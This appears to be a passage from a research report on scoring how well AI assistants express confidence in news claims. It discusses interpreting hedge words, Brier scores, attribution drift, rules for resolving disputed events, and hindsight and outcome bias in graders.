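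The claim attached to a probability word can distort how a grading model reads the word. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others showing that models give the same expression a higher number when they believe the statement it qualifies. People do this too, but much less. A grading model that had learned the inquiry's result during training might therefore read "likely" as stronger in an answer that turned out to be right. One precaution is to replace the claim with a placeholder, so that the model receives only "It is likely that X".

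The grading model should also estimate how much confidence an answer expresses without judging the answer's quality. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the better of two responses from models that handle images. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4V favoured hedged wording, while a measure of how well each response matched its input showed almost no such preference. A grader with GPT-4V's preference would reward an assistant for hedging every claim.

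### Whether the words track the truth

Readers need claims marked "likely" to be true more often than claims marked "possibly". Sadi and colleagues tested this by asking five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" On about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. They got 52% of the rest wrong. They hedged only 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

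Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. This figure depends on the coding, which counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement. "A southern missile likely hit the terminal" and "A southern missile hit the terminal" would have received the same code. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% compared with 40%). But in a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one would have the more uncertain wording only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

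In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined human studies, the earliest from 1967 and 1982, into a table of values for 115 individual phrases. They then prompted GPT-4o to use such phrases when answering science questions, and fitted the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

| Phrase | Value from human studies | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
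|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The fitted numbers behind these large gaps are shaky. The zero for "likely" probably reflects a handful of answers, rather than GPT-4o never being right when it used the word. Three quite different phrases, "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely", share the value 0.355, which also suggests thin data. It is safer to conclude that the human table is an unreliable guide to when GPT-4o is right. On a set of school mathematics problems, the table ranked the model's answers worse than chance would.

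Public assistants should still be judged using the probabilities people assign to each phrase. If GPT-4o is right 36% of the time when it writes "very likely", translating the phrase as 36% makes the model perfectly calibrated by definition, and the score no longer reflects its overconfidence. A user who reads "very likely" still comes away about 85% sure. Values fitted to the model's accuracy are useful for predicting which answers to trust.

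A model might still use these words consistently, even if it doesn't use them as people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions, measuring each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase. Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error rose to 0.12 to 0.29. The averages for different phrases were also close together. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user would therefore learn little about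 an assistant's confidence from whether it said "probably" or "likely".

### Three ways to get a probability

Liu and Cohan estimated each model's confidence in an answer by having it answer the same question again several times and using a second model to check which of the new answers contradicted the original. The confidence is 1 minus the share that contradict it, so if 6 of 20 new answers contradict the statement that the missile was southern, the confidence is 0.7. The other two approaches are to ask the assistant for a number and to infer one from its wording.

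Sampling measures how stable the assistant's answer is. An assistant that names the south in half its attempts and the north in the other half is unsure, even if each answer sounds certain. But stability is misleading when all the evidence comes from one source. If every search at ten o'clock returns the same ten articles repeating the northern accusation, all 20 answers may name the south. The method then gives 100% confidence based on one government's statement. Sampling still shows whether the answer a user got was typical.

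An evaluator can ask the assistant for a percentage and put the reply directly into the scoring formula. This is easy, but it measures what the assistant reports on request, and most users never ask for a number. Asking may also change the rest of the answer. The number can also be uninformative. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Tanneru and others in which models asked for their confidence nearly always gave figures close to the maximum, whether or not they were right.

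Inferring the probability from the wording measures the commitment that an ordinary user sees. This approach takes the most work and depends on the graders, but anyone can grade a saved answer years later. Sampling answers and asking for a number have to happen at ten o'clock, before the web pages change.

Terranova and colleagues compared all three approaches on 1,000 exam questions in each language. Sampling gave better-calibrated confidence than wording did, and stated numbers came last. A fourth approach did best. It used the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, which in this test were the letters of four answer options. Outsiders often cannot see these probabilities, and the cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty fields for them. The ranking may also not hold for breaking news, where the assistant searches the web and has no list of answers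 to choose from.

For public assistants, the main score should come from the wording, because users act on it. It would be useful to also ask the assistant for a probability at the same time, in a separate conversation, and compare the two. If graders read the prose as 95% and the assistant gives 60%, the prose overstates the assistant's confidence.

### Counting hedges

Counting hedge words removes the need for graders. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) does this in one of its tests. An AI agent searches for subjects on which another model, GPT-4o mini, is overconfident. It asks about contested matters, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation or what caused the Bronze Age collapse, and a program counts an answer as unhedged only if it contains no words from a list of hedges. The agent then tests whether more than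 33% of the answers on a subject are unhedged, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time on contested topics.

This suits the paper's purpose of testing a statistical method for avoiding false discoveries about AI behaviour. The program always gives the same result for the same text and costs almost nothing to run. But it is a weak measure of overconfidence. "A southern missile hit the terminal, which may take months to repair" contains a hedge, but only about the repairs. "Investigators have not established whose missile it was" is more cautious, yet it might contain no word on the list. Longer answers are also more likely to include a "may", and the 33% threshold doesn't vary with the strength of the evidence on each question.

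*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinize AI answers in real conversations, uses similar word lists and counts a feature as present if it appears anywhere in the response. According to the study's codebook, these measures detect surface expressions, not whether the model was calibrated or correct.

To check whether a hedge was warranted, the evaluator has to identify the claim it qualifies and compare that claim with the truth. Sadi and colleagues did this with questions whose answers they already had. With disputed events, the evaluator has to wait until they are resolved, then group the claims by the hedge used and calculate what share of each group proved true. If claims introduced by "likely" prove true as often as those introduced by "possibly", the assistant's choice between the two words doesn't indicate which claims are more likely to be true.

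### When the ministry says so

Attribution creates a different problem, because it puts one claim inside another. For example, an assistant might answer, "The northern government says a southern missile hit the terminal." An evaluator who checks only whether the government made that claim will mark the answer correct on 3 March and again after the inquiry clears the south. An evaluator who treats the answer as a flat assertion that a southern missile hit the terminal will penalize the assistant for an accurate report.

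It is better to score the attribution and the claim separately. The first score depends on whether the named source made the statement and whether the answer reports it faithfully, which evaluators can usually check within the hour. For the second, readers estimate the probability of the claim after reading the answer, and the evaluator scores their estimates once the inquiry has reported. An assistant that invents the accusation fails the first test even if the missile turns out to be southern. An assistant that quotes the accusation accurately but omits the southern denial passes the first test and may do badly on the second.

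The second mark requires readers who have not heard about the explosion. The evaluator shows them the answer, then asks how likely they think it is that a southern missile hit the terminal. "The northern government confirmed that the missile was southern" presents the accusation as fact, so graders should treat it as the assistant's own assertion. Replacing "confirmed" with "says" would leave the question open.

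It may be unfair to hold an assistant responsible for what readers make of an accurate quotation, because some people will believe their government whatever else the answer contains. A comparison group can show how much the assistant's omission contributed. If readers of the quotation alone arrive at 75%, and readers who also see the southern denial arrive at 50%, the omission accounts for 25 points, which the assistant could have avoided by adding one sentence. The evaluator should still report the two marks side by side, because a single total would let accurate quotation make up for a misleading selection.

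Attributions also get lost between the source and the answer. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers). Each tool answered five questions, from broad to very specific, with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages for what it writes.

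The tools rarely invented names or figures. More often they overinterpreted, such as by stating without evidence that an article was for a general audience. They also turned opinions into facts, which Hagar and colleagues call "attribution drift". For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a tool kept a hedge but dropped the source, writing "is seen as" without saying by whom. In the grain terminal example, the same drift would turn "the northern government says" into "a southern missile hit the terminal", even though every article the assistant found had attributed the claim to the government.

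The percentages come from 40 answers on a single subject, and one person coded them all, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The 13% for NotebookLM is two answers out of 15. The study still shows that attribution drift happens in widely used products and that a check for invented facts would miss it. A grader can catch the drift by checking whether the cited page asserts each claim in the answer or attributes it to someone.

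### Support from a page, and which page

Even a claim that matches its source may be false, because the source may be wrong. To test for this, Vykopal and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat with 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. Some prompts came from a user who wanted to check the claim, and others from a user who already believed it. To measure what they call groundedness, they split each response into small units, checked whether the cited pages supported each one, and recorded whether the supporting page was credible. They could then identify answers that represent their sources accurately but rest on disinformation.

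The source ratings came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sites, and sites without a rating were left out. Credible sources made up 86% of Perplexity's citations, 80% of Qwen Chat's, 75% of GPT-4o's and 71% of GPT-5's. Low-credibility sources made up between 0.7% and 2.3%, and the highest share for any assistant on a single subject was GPT-4o's 4.6% on the war in Ukraine. These small shares add up when an answer has many links, and about 15% of GPT-5's conversations cited at least one disinformation source. The user's attitude made little difference.

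These results probably overstate how well the assistants would handle breaking news. Fact-checkers had already checked every claim, and around 89% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. No such page exists an hour after an explosion. Credibility ratings are also of limited use when two governments disagree, because a reputable newspaper's accurate quotation of the northern accusation is not evidence about the missile.

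*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines what models do when sources contradict each other. The researchers gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the researchers attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how far naming the sources shifted the model's choice between the two versions. The models tended to favour government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. The researchers' training method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

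Most of the models also chose a side when given a third option, "Can't be answered". Two versions of OLMo-2 gave that option an average probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59%, which fell to 46% when the tables included named sources.

Preferring government agencies makes sense when a civil registry and a stranger disagree about someone's nationality, since the registry has records and no reason to lie. In the grain terminal case, both sources are governments with a great deal at stake. Trusting governments doesn't settle which one to believe, so a model may favor the version that appears more often. The models in this study are older and smaller than those behind today's leading assistants, which may handle repetition better. A grader can guard against the effect of repetition by tracing each claim to its origin.

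### Vague hedges and false precision

Forethought would penalize hedging that hides commitments and reward crisp summaries whose citations readers can trace. An assistant that writes "Some reports suggest southern involvement may be possible" gets credit for foresight if the missile was southern, and has an excuse if it was not. Averaging the Brier score over readers' interpretations penalizes such wording, because the variance in those interpretations is added to the score whichever side proves right.

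Under that rule, the best answer gives a probability that everyone reads the same way, which in practice means a number. But a number may suggest precision that nobody has. At ten o'clock the evidence consists of two accusations, and an assistant that reports "62%" appears to have calculated something. Terranova and colleagues found that readers take ordinary hedges as ranges, and a range may be a more honest description of what anyone knows.

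The objection is a good reason to avoid "62%", but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether. "Somewhere between 50% and 70%" is also explicit, and if readers spread their estimates evenly over that range, the variance adds only 0.003 to the Brier score. An assistant that believes 62% and rounds it to "about 60%" worsens its expected score by only 0.0004. The assistant can also give its reasons, for instance that the only evidence so far comes from the two governments.

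The table below scores four answers on the claim "A southern missile hit the terminal", using the average over five invented readers.

| Answer at ten o'clock | Probabilities the readers take from it | Brier score if the claim is true | Brier score if the claim is false | Did the named source say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A southern missile hit the terminal." | 90%, 95%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 0.003 | 0.923 | No source named |
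| "This cannot be verified." | 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% | 0.270 | 0.270 | No source named |
| "The northern government says a southern missile hit the terminal." | 40%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.150 | 0.470 | Yes |
| "There is about a 60% chance that a southern missile hit the terminal." | 60% from all five | 0.160 | 0.360 | No source named |

If the evidence justified 60%, the explicit probability would have the best expected score, 0.240. "This cannot be verified" would come next with 0.270, followed by the attributed claim with 0.278 and the flat assertion with 0.371. The middle two are close enough that a different panel of readers could reverse their order. Adding the southern denial to the attributed claim would probably bring readers' estimates closer together, and the answer would keep its separate mark for quoting the northern government correctly.

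## Deciding when the truth is known, and judging fairly in hindsight

Each saved answer about the grain terminal has two possible scores, one if the missile was southern and one if it was not. An evaluator who has already read the answers when deciding which score applies may be tempted to accept an inquiry because its findings suit a favourite assistant, or to wait for a different inquiry if they don't. Evaluators usually guard against this by writing the resolution rule together with the question, before anyone knows the truth.

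### Writing the rule in advance

For the grain terminal, the researchers might write this on the evening of 3 March:

The claim is that a missile fired by southern forces hit the terminal. The researchers settle it using the final published report of investigators who examined the debris and whom neither government chose. They count the claim as true if the investigators found it more likely true than false, and as false if the investigators found the opposite. If two such reports disagree, or no report reaching either finding appears within two years, the claim is unsettled. If the investigators later reverse their finding, the new finding replaces the old one and the researchers publish both scores.

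Evaluators can fix the list of acceptable sources before anyone looks for evidence, as Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. To build it, they first drew up a list of 1,397 web domains belonging to vetted bodies, such as ministries, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might give away the verdict. Three annotators then judged each claim from the same stored pages.

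This kind of list works well for "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", because the government runs the service and has no reason to mislead people about the price. It would fail for the grain terminal, where the government websites belong to the accuser and the accused. A rule for disputed events must exclude interested parties as well as anonymous websites.

Investigators use different standards of proof. UN commissions of inquiry commonly look for "reasonable grounds to believe" something, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. An acquittal may mean only that the prosecutors lacked evidence, so scorers should not mark a claim as false because of one.

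The deadline can also change which questions resolve. A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The Dutch Safety Board identified it as a Buk missile in October 2015, and a Dutch court convicted three men over the attack in November 2022. A two-year deadline would have been long enough to resolve a question about the weapon, but not one that depended on a conviction. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether preliminary findings count, such as an interim military finding on the Minab school strike. It seems best to record interim findings with their dates and leave them out of the main score.

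The forecasting site Metaculus can resolve a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can tell what happened, or annul it when the question itself was faulty. It doesn't score forecasts in either case. Researchers should keep the same distinction, because it shows whether the problem was in the evidence or in how the question was written.

Polymarket, where people bet money on events, took bets on Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election under a rule that named two sources but left unclear which one would decide if they disagreed. The rule made official Venezuelan information the primary source but said that a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. The electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition published tally sheets showing a large victory for Edmundo González. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token, and they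 chose González. They may well have been right about who won more votes, but bettors who had relied on the official source felt cheated. Token holders may also have bets on the result, so a research team should choose resolvers with no stake in which assistant wins.

### When inquiries disagree

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City killed many people sheltering there. The Health Ministry in Hamas-run Gaza blamed an Israeli air strike. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which denied responsibility.

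Within about a week, American, French, Canadian and British officials had judged that a rocket from Gaza was the more likely cause. Human Rights Watch concluded in November that the evidence pointed to a rocket-propelled munition of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and called for a full investigation. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, disputed the misfired-rocket account in February 2024 but did not establish what caused the explosion.

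This claim would be unsettled under the rule written for the grain terminal, because none of these bodies had published an examination of the munition's remains. Under a looser rule, resolvers might count the published assessments and resolve the claim against an Israeli strike. But the assessments are not independent, because the four governments are allies that share intelligence and several analyses drew on the same videos. *The New York Times* found that one widely cited video most likely showed a different projectile, so any assessment that relied on it has less support. Forethought proposes software that would trace each claim back through its citations and detect circular ones. Resolvers could trace citations by hand and count several reports that rest on one video as a single piece of evidence.

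If the event is split into separate claims, graders can score some of them. Photographs from the next morning showed burned cars and hospital buildings still standing, which refuted early posts saying the hospital had been destroyed. The death toll remains disputed. The ministry eventually gave 471, while American intelligence estimated between 100 and 300.

The evaluator can handle the question of who was responsible in three ways: drop the claim, score each answer against a probability agreed by a panel, or calculate a separate score under each finding. The table shows Brier scores for three invented answers to the claim that an Israeli munition caused the explosion, with an invented panel probability of 20%.

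| Probability the answer gave | Score if the claim is false | Score if the claim is true | Expected score at the panel's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Because the Brier score is proper, the assistant gets its best (lowest) expected score by matching the panel's probability. That is defensible if the panel is good, but the score then measures agreement with a few people's opinion and should carry less authority than a score based on a finding.

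Dropping the claim is simplest, but it removes any penalty for reckless certainty about events that are never resolved, which may be the most politically important ones. Scoring the claim under each inquiry's finding avoids choosing between them. This produces two rankings, but in a set of 40 claims a single disputed claim can change an assistant's average by at most 0.025. If the ranking is the same either way, the dispute about al-Ahli does not affect the comparison. A sensible default is to leave such claims out of the main score, publish how many there were, and report whether including them under either finding would change the order.

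Niwa and colleagues used a different default when their annotators disagreed. If one annotator judged a claim supported or refuted and the other two saw too little evidence, they kept the one verdict, because that annotator had cited a passage. This makes sense when the other two have overlooked a page. In a dispute between governments, the same rule would let one annotator who trusted a ministry's statement overrule two who did not. Even with this rule, 29% of the claims were labelled "not enough info".

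### Outcome labels and evidence labels

Once an inquiry has reported, the outcome label for the grain terminal claim is "false", but the evidence label for ten o'clock on 3 March is still "not yet known". Evaluators disagree about which label should decide whether an answer was good.

The case against outcome labels is that they punish sound answers for bad luck. Suppose the evidence at the cut-off justified 80% confidence in a claim. If the claim proves false, as one such claim in five will, an assistant that said 80% is penalized 0.64, while one that said 50% is penalized 0.25. Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality.

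The defence of scoring by outcome is that luck averages out over many claims. An assistant that says 80% scores worse than one that says 50% only if more than 35% of its claims prove false. If 80% is the right level of confidence and the claims are independent, the chance of that is 12% with ten claims and 3% with twenty. An evaluator who uses outcome labels should therefore avoid drawing conclusions from individual answers.

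Outcome labels are also harder for the research team to skew, because they depend on where the missile came from rather than on the team's judgment of what the evidence supported at ten o'clock. Suppose every newspaper and the graders had accepted the northern accusation. The graders would label the claim "probably true" and mark down an assistant that had noticed a flaw in the government's video. Only the inquiry would show that the assistant was right. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a test of AI judges that rate investment advice before the returns are known, likewise warns that using an untested AI judge in place of a missing outcome "replaces a known noise source with an unknown bias".

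Unlike outcomes, evidence labels are available for every event, including those that nobody investigates, and they allow full credit for "not yet known". JSFactCheckBench shows that people can produce them with some consistency. Each label holds as of a stated reference time, such as 15 February 2026, and annotators used only evidence available by then. The reference time matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them, but the new annotators saw the passage that had decided the original label, which made their task easier. The work cost about $7.50 per claim.

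Niwa and colleagues set the reference time at the date when they collected the pages, so they never had to work out what was known at an earlier date. They acknowledge that the benchmark cannot reproduce judgements for an arbitrary past date. A grader who starts work after the inquiry into the grain terminal has to reproduce judgements of that kind.

Baron and Hershey note that an outcome is fair evidence about even a single decision when the decision-maker may have known things that the judge does not. A bad outcome then suggests that what they knew was unfavourable. This applies to an AI assistant when nobody saved the pages it read. If it said "southern" and the missile was northern, it may have ignored a page suggesting the missile was northern. Saving the pages removes this uncertainty, and the outcome then adds nothing to a judgement of how well the assistant used them.

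The two labels can work together, and *LiveFact*, the benchmark built on news from November 2025, uses both. For public assistants, outcome scores over many claims are the better basis for a ranking, while evidence labels can help explain individual errors. For example, an assistant that gave a false claim a 95% probability of being true was overconfident if the evidence supported "not yet known", but unlucky if the evidence supported 95%.

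### What knowing the outcome does to a grader

The classic evidence that people cannot easily reconstruct what was knowable comes from experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Others read the same passage with an added final sentence that gave one of the four as the actual outcome. For most groups, that sentence was false.

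Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them students gave a higher probability to an outcome when they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students, for instance, the average for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. The outcome students read about also changed how relevant they found particular facts. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7 if they had read of a British victory, and at 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha victory.

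In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. A grader has a similar task when deciding what an assistant could have known.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large effect (0.60 standard deviations). The bias is plausible enough, and easy enough to prevent, that evaluators should not rely on graders to ignore what they know, though it would be rash to assume that every grader will be about 9 points off.

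Baron and Hershey studied a separate problem they called outcome bias. They told people the exact odds, so that knowing the result could not change anyone's estimate of the risk, and asked them to rate the decision. In one case, a man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and extend his life but killed 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, twenty undergraduates gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

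The bias appeared even when a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Baron and Hershey asked eight people from the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

This result has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Evaluations differed between the endings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 Americans, found average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. In that version, the failed operation carried a 2% risk of death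 and the successful one 8%, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating.

A grader who knows the missile was northern could have both biases. Hindsight bias makes the southern denial look more convincing than it did on 3 March, and outcome bias makes an answer that leaned towards blaming the south look careless, even if the grader agrees the evidence supported it.

### Whether AI graders do better

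Recent models may show less hindsight bias than people, at least in simple cases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. Models estimated how likely each sequel was. In separate conversations, they were told that one sequel had happened and asked to ignore this and estimate its probability from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last at two levels of reasoning effort, all gave slightly lower probabilities than they had without knowing the outcome. The drop was at least 1 to 2 points in three of the four model setups.

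This is the opposite of hindsight bias and may be an overcorrection. Without the instruction to ignore the outcome, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher. The situations came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. Judging what happens next in an everyday situation is also much simpler than weighing two governments' accusations.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, give a stronger reason not to rely on instructions. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling the models to answer as if they had not seen these details moved their answers further from the ones they gave when the details were left out. For GPT-4.1, the average gap rose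 from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. The reliable solution was to send the question, without those details, to a fresh copy of the model. An evaluator can likewise leave out the result of an inquiry when sending a question to a fresh copy.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test that is closer to grading news answers. A model reads evaluators' verbal assessment of a quantity and judges what number they had estimated, sometimes while also seeing the true value. The model shows hindsight bias if seeing the true value shifts its judgement towards that value. Researchers could adapt this test by asking an AI grader what probability an answer conveyed, with and without showing it the inquiry's finding.

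Grading the reasoning in an answer is harder still. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a fault much like outcome bias among the known faults of AI judges: they tend to give high scores to correct conclusions with flawed reasoning and low scores to wrong conclusions with valid logic. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of AI forecasting, an AI judge rated the reasoning behind forecasts from 1 to 5. Its scores differed by 0.42 on average from those of people who did not know which model had written the forecast and had not seen the judge's output. The researchers consider this close agreement, but an error of 0.42 is not small if competing models' averages are close to GPT-5's 3.88.

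An AI that resolves claims should also work without seeing the assistant's answer. Niwa and colleagues gave a Japanese model, LLM-jp-4, the passage needed to check each claim, and it labelled 54% of claims "supported". When they added the original question and the full AI answer, the share rose to 93%, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

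*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority voting among a panel of AI judges does not reliably improve accuracy, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Blind grading and frozen archives

The simplest remedy is to finish the grading before the truth is known. Between 3 and 17 March, graders can read the saved answers, estimate the confidence each one expresses and record what they think the evidence supported at ten o'clock. When the inquiry reports, a program calculates the scores. The graders should submit their judgements in writing because they may misremember them later. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

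If the dispute is already over, the evaluator needs graders who have not heard the result. Such people are easier to find for obscure events than for famous ones. An AI grader may have learned the result in training. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether a model asked to reason as of a past date draws on later events, and estimates when its usable knowledge actually ends. It covered 15 models, and auditing a mid-priced commercial one cost about $19 to $30. An evaluator could use such a test to choose a grader whose knowledge ends before the inquiry's report.

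Blind graders still need the right evidence, so the archive should contain the pages as they stood at ten o'clock, including images, videos and the order of the search results. Searching again later with a date filter is a poor substitute because the results can reveal later information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes an AI forecasting system, estimated that this happened in 1.65% of the system's search results, but found no material effect on its scores. Still, if each result independently had that chance of leaking, a search that returned ten results would contain at least one leak about 15% of the time.

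Evidence written up after the answer is known can give it away without stating it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines medical tests for AI whose cases come from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Models diagnosed patients much more easily from these case histories than from a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. Some of the difference may reflect extra detail, so the difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. A summary of the grain terminal evidence written after 17 March would have the same problem, because its writer would know which details to include.

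### A reference forecast from the same hour

Another way to separate bad judgement from bad luck is to compare the assistant with people who saw the same evidence. A panel can read the archived pages at ten o'clock and state a probability. If nobody is available then, people who have not heard about the event can do this later from the frozen archive. The assistant can also be compared with a prediction market, if one exists and enough people trade on it, or with a simple rule based on earlier disputes, such as "the first accusation is right 40% of the time".

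The evaluator then calculates the skill score, which is 1 minus the assistant's average Brier score divided by the reference's. It is 0 if the assistant did no better than the reference and negative if it did worse. Suppose the assistant gave the southern missile 80%, the panel gave it 75%, and the missile was northern. The assistant's Brier score is 0.64 and the panel's is 0.5625, so the skill score is −0.14. If the reference were a constant 50% instead, the skill score would be −1.56. The comparison with the panel shows that the evidence misled almost everyone who saw it and that the assistant was only slightly more confident than they were.

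These single-claim figures are only for illustration. In practice, the ratio should use averages over the whole set of claims, because the ratio for one claim can be misleading. For example, if the panel gave 98% to a claim that proved true and the assistant gave 90%, the assistant's skill would be −24 even though both did well.

Subtracting one score from the other avoids this problem. If the assistant says 80% and the panel 70%, the assistant gains 0.05 on the panel when the claim is true and loses 0.15 when it is false. The outcome therefore changes the gap between their scores by 0.20, whereas it changes the assistant's Brier score alone by 0.60. Because luck affects the gap less, the evaluator needs fewer claims to detect a real difference. The panel must not consult the assistants, however, or the comparison will hide any mistakes they share.

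### Which events get resolved

Investigators choose which events to examine, but the parties involved control some of the evidence. A government that expects to be cleared has more reason to hand over any debris it holds. Investigators are also more likely to examine an event with many deaths, foreign victims or good video than a shell strike on a remote farm.

This can distort the results greatly. Suppose that half of all accusations of a certain kind are true. The accused governments cooperate when they are innocent, so inquiries reach a finding in 60% of the false cases but only 20% of the true ones. Only a quarter of the resolved claims will then be true. An assistant that always says 25% will score 0.19 on them, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so the evaluator will reward it for believing denials. If every case could be resolved, the same assistant would score 0.31, worse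 than always saying 50%.

Registering every question when the event breaks shows how large this bias might be, though it does not remove it. The evaluator can report the share of claims that never resolved and check whether assistants were more confident about those. The evaluator can also calculate the best and worst scores that the missing findings could produce. Suppose an assistant averages 0.18 on 30 resolved claims and gave 80% to each of 10 unresolved ones. Its score over all 40 lies between 0.145, if all ten were true, and 0.295, if all were false. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the assistant could be better or worse than that baseline. Jhang applied a similar worst-case check to missing answers, and one apparent effect disappeared because of a single missing item out of 90.

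### How much forty claims are worth

Claims about the same event tend to be true or false together. If the missile was northern, then "southern forces fired it", "it came from the south" and "the southern government's denial was a lie" are all false. An assistant that accepted the accusation gets all three wrong because of one mistake, and counting them as three independent failures exaggerates the evidence against it.

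There is a standard correction. If an evaluator has n claims, with m about each event, and the scores of any two claims about the same event have correlation ρ, the set carries as much information about the average score as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims. With 40 claims from 5 events, 8 about each, and a correlation of 0.5, this is 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 40 / 4.5, or about 9.

In the earlier comparison, the assistant that rightly says 80% has an expected lead of 0.09 over the one that always says 50%, but the lead on a single claim has a standard deviation of 0.24. With 40 independent claims, the standard error of the average lead is 0.038, so the difference would usually be visible. With the equivalent of 9 claims, the standard error is 0.08, almost as large as the lead.

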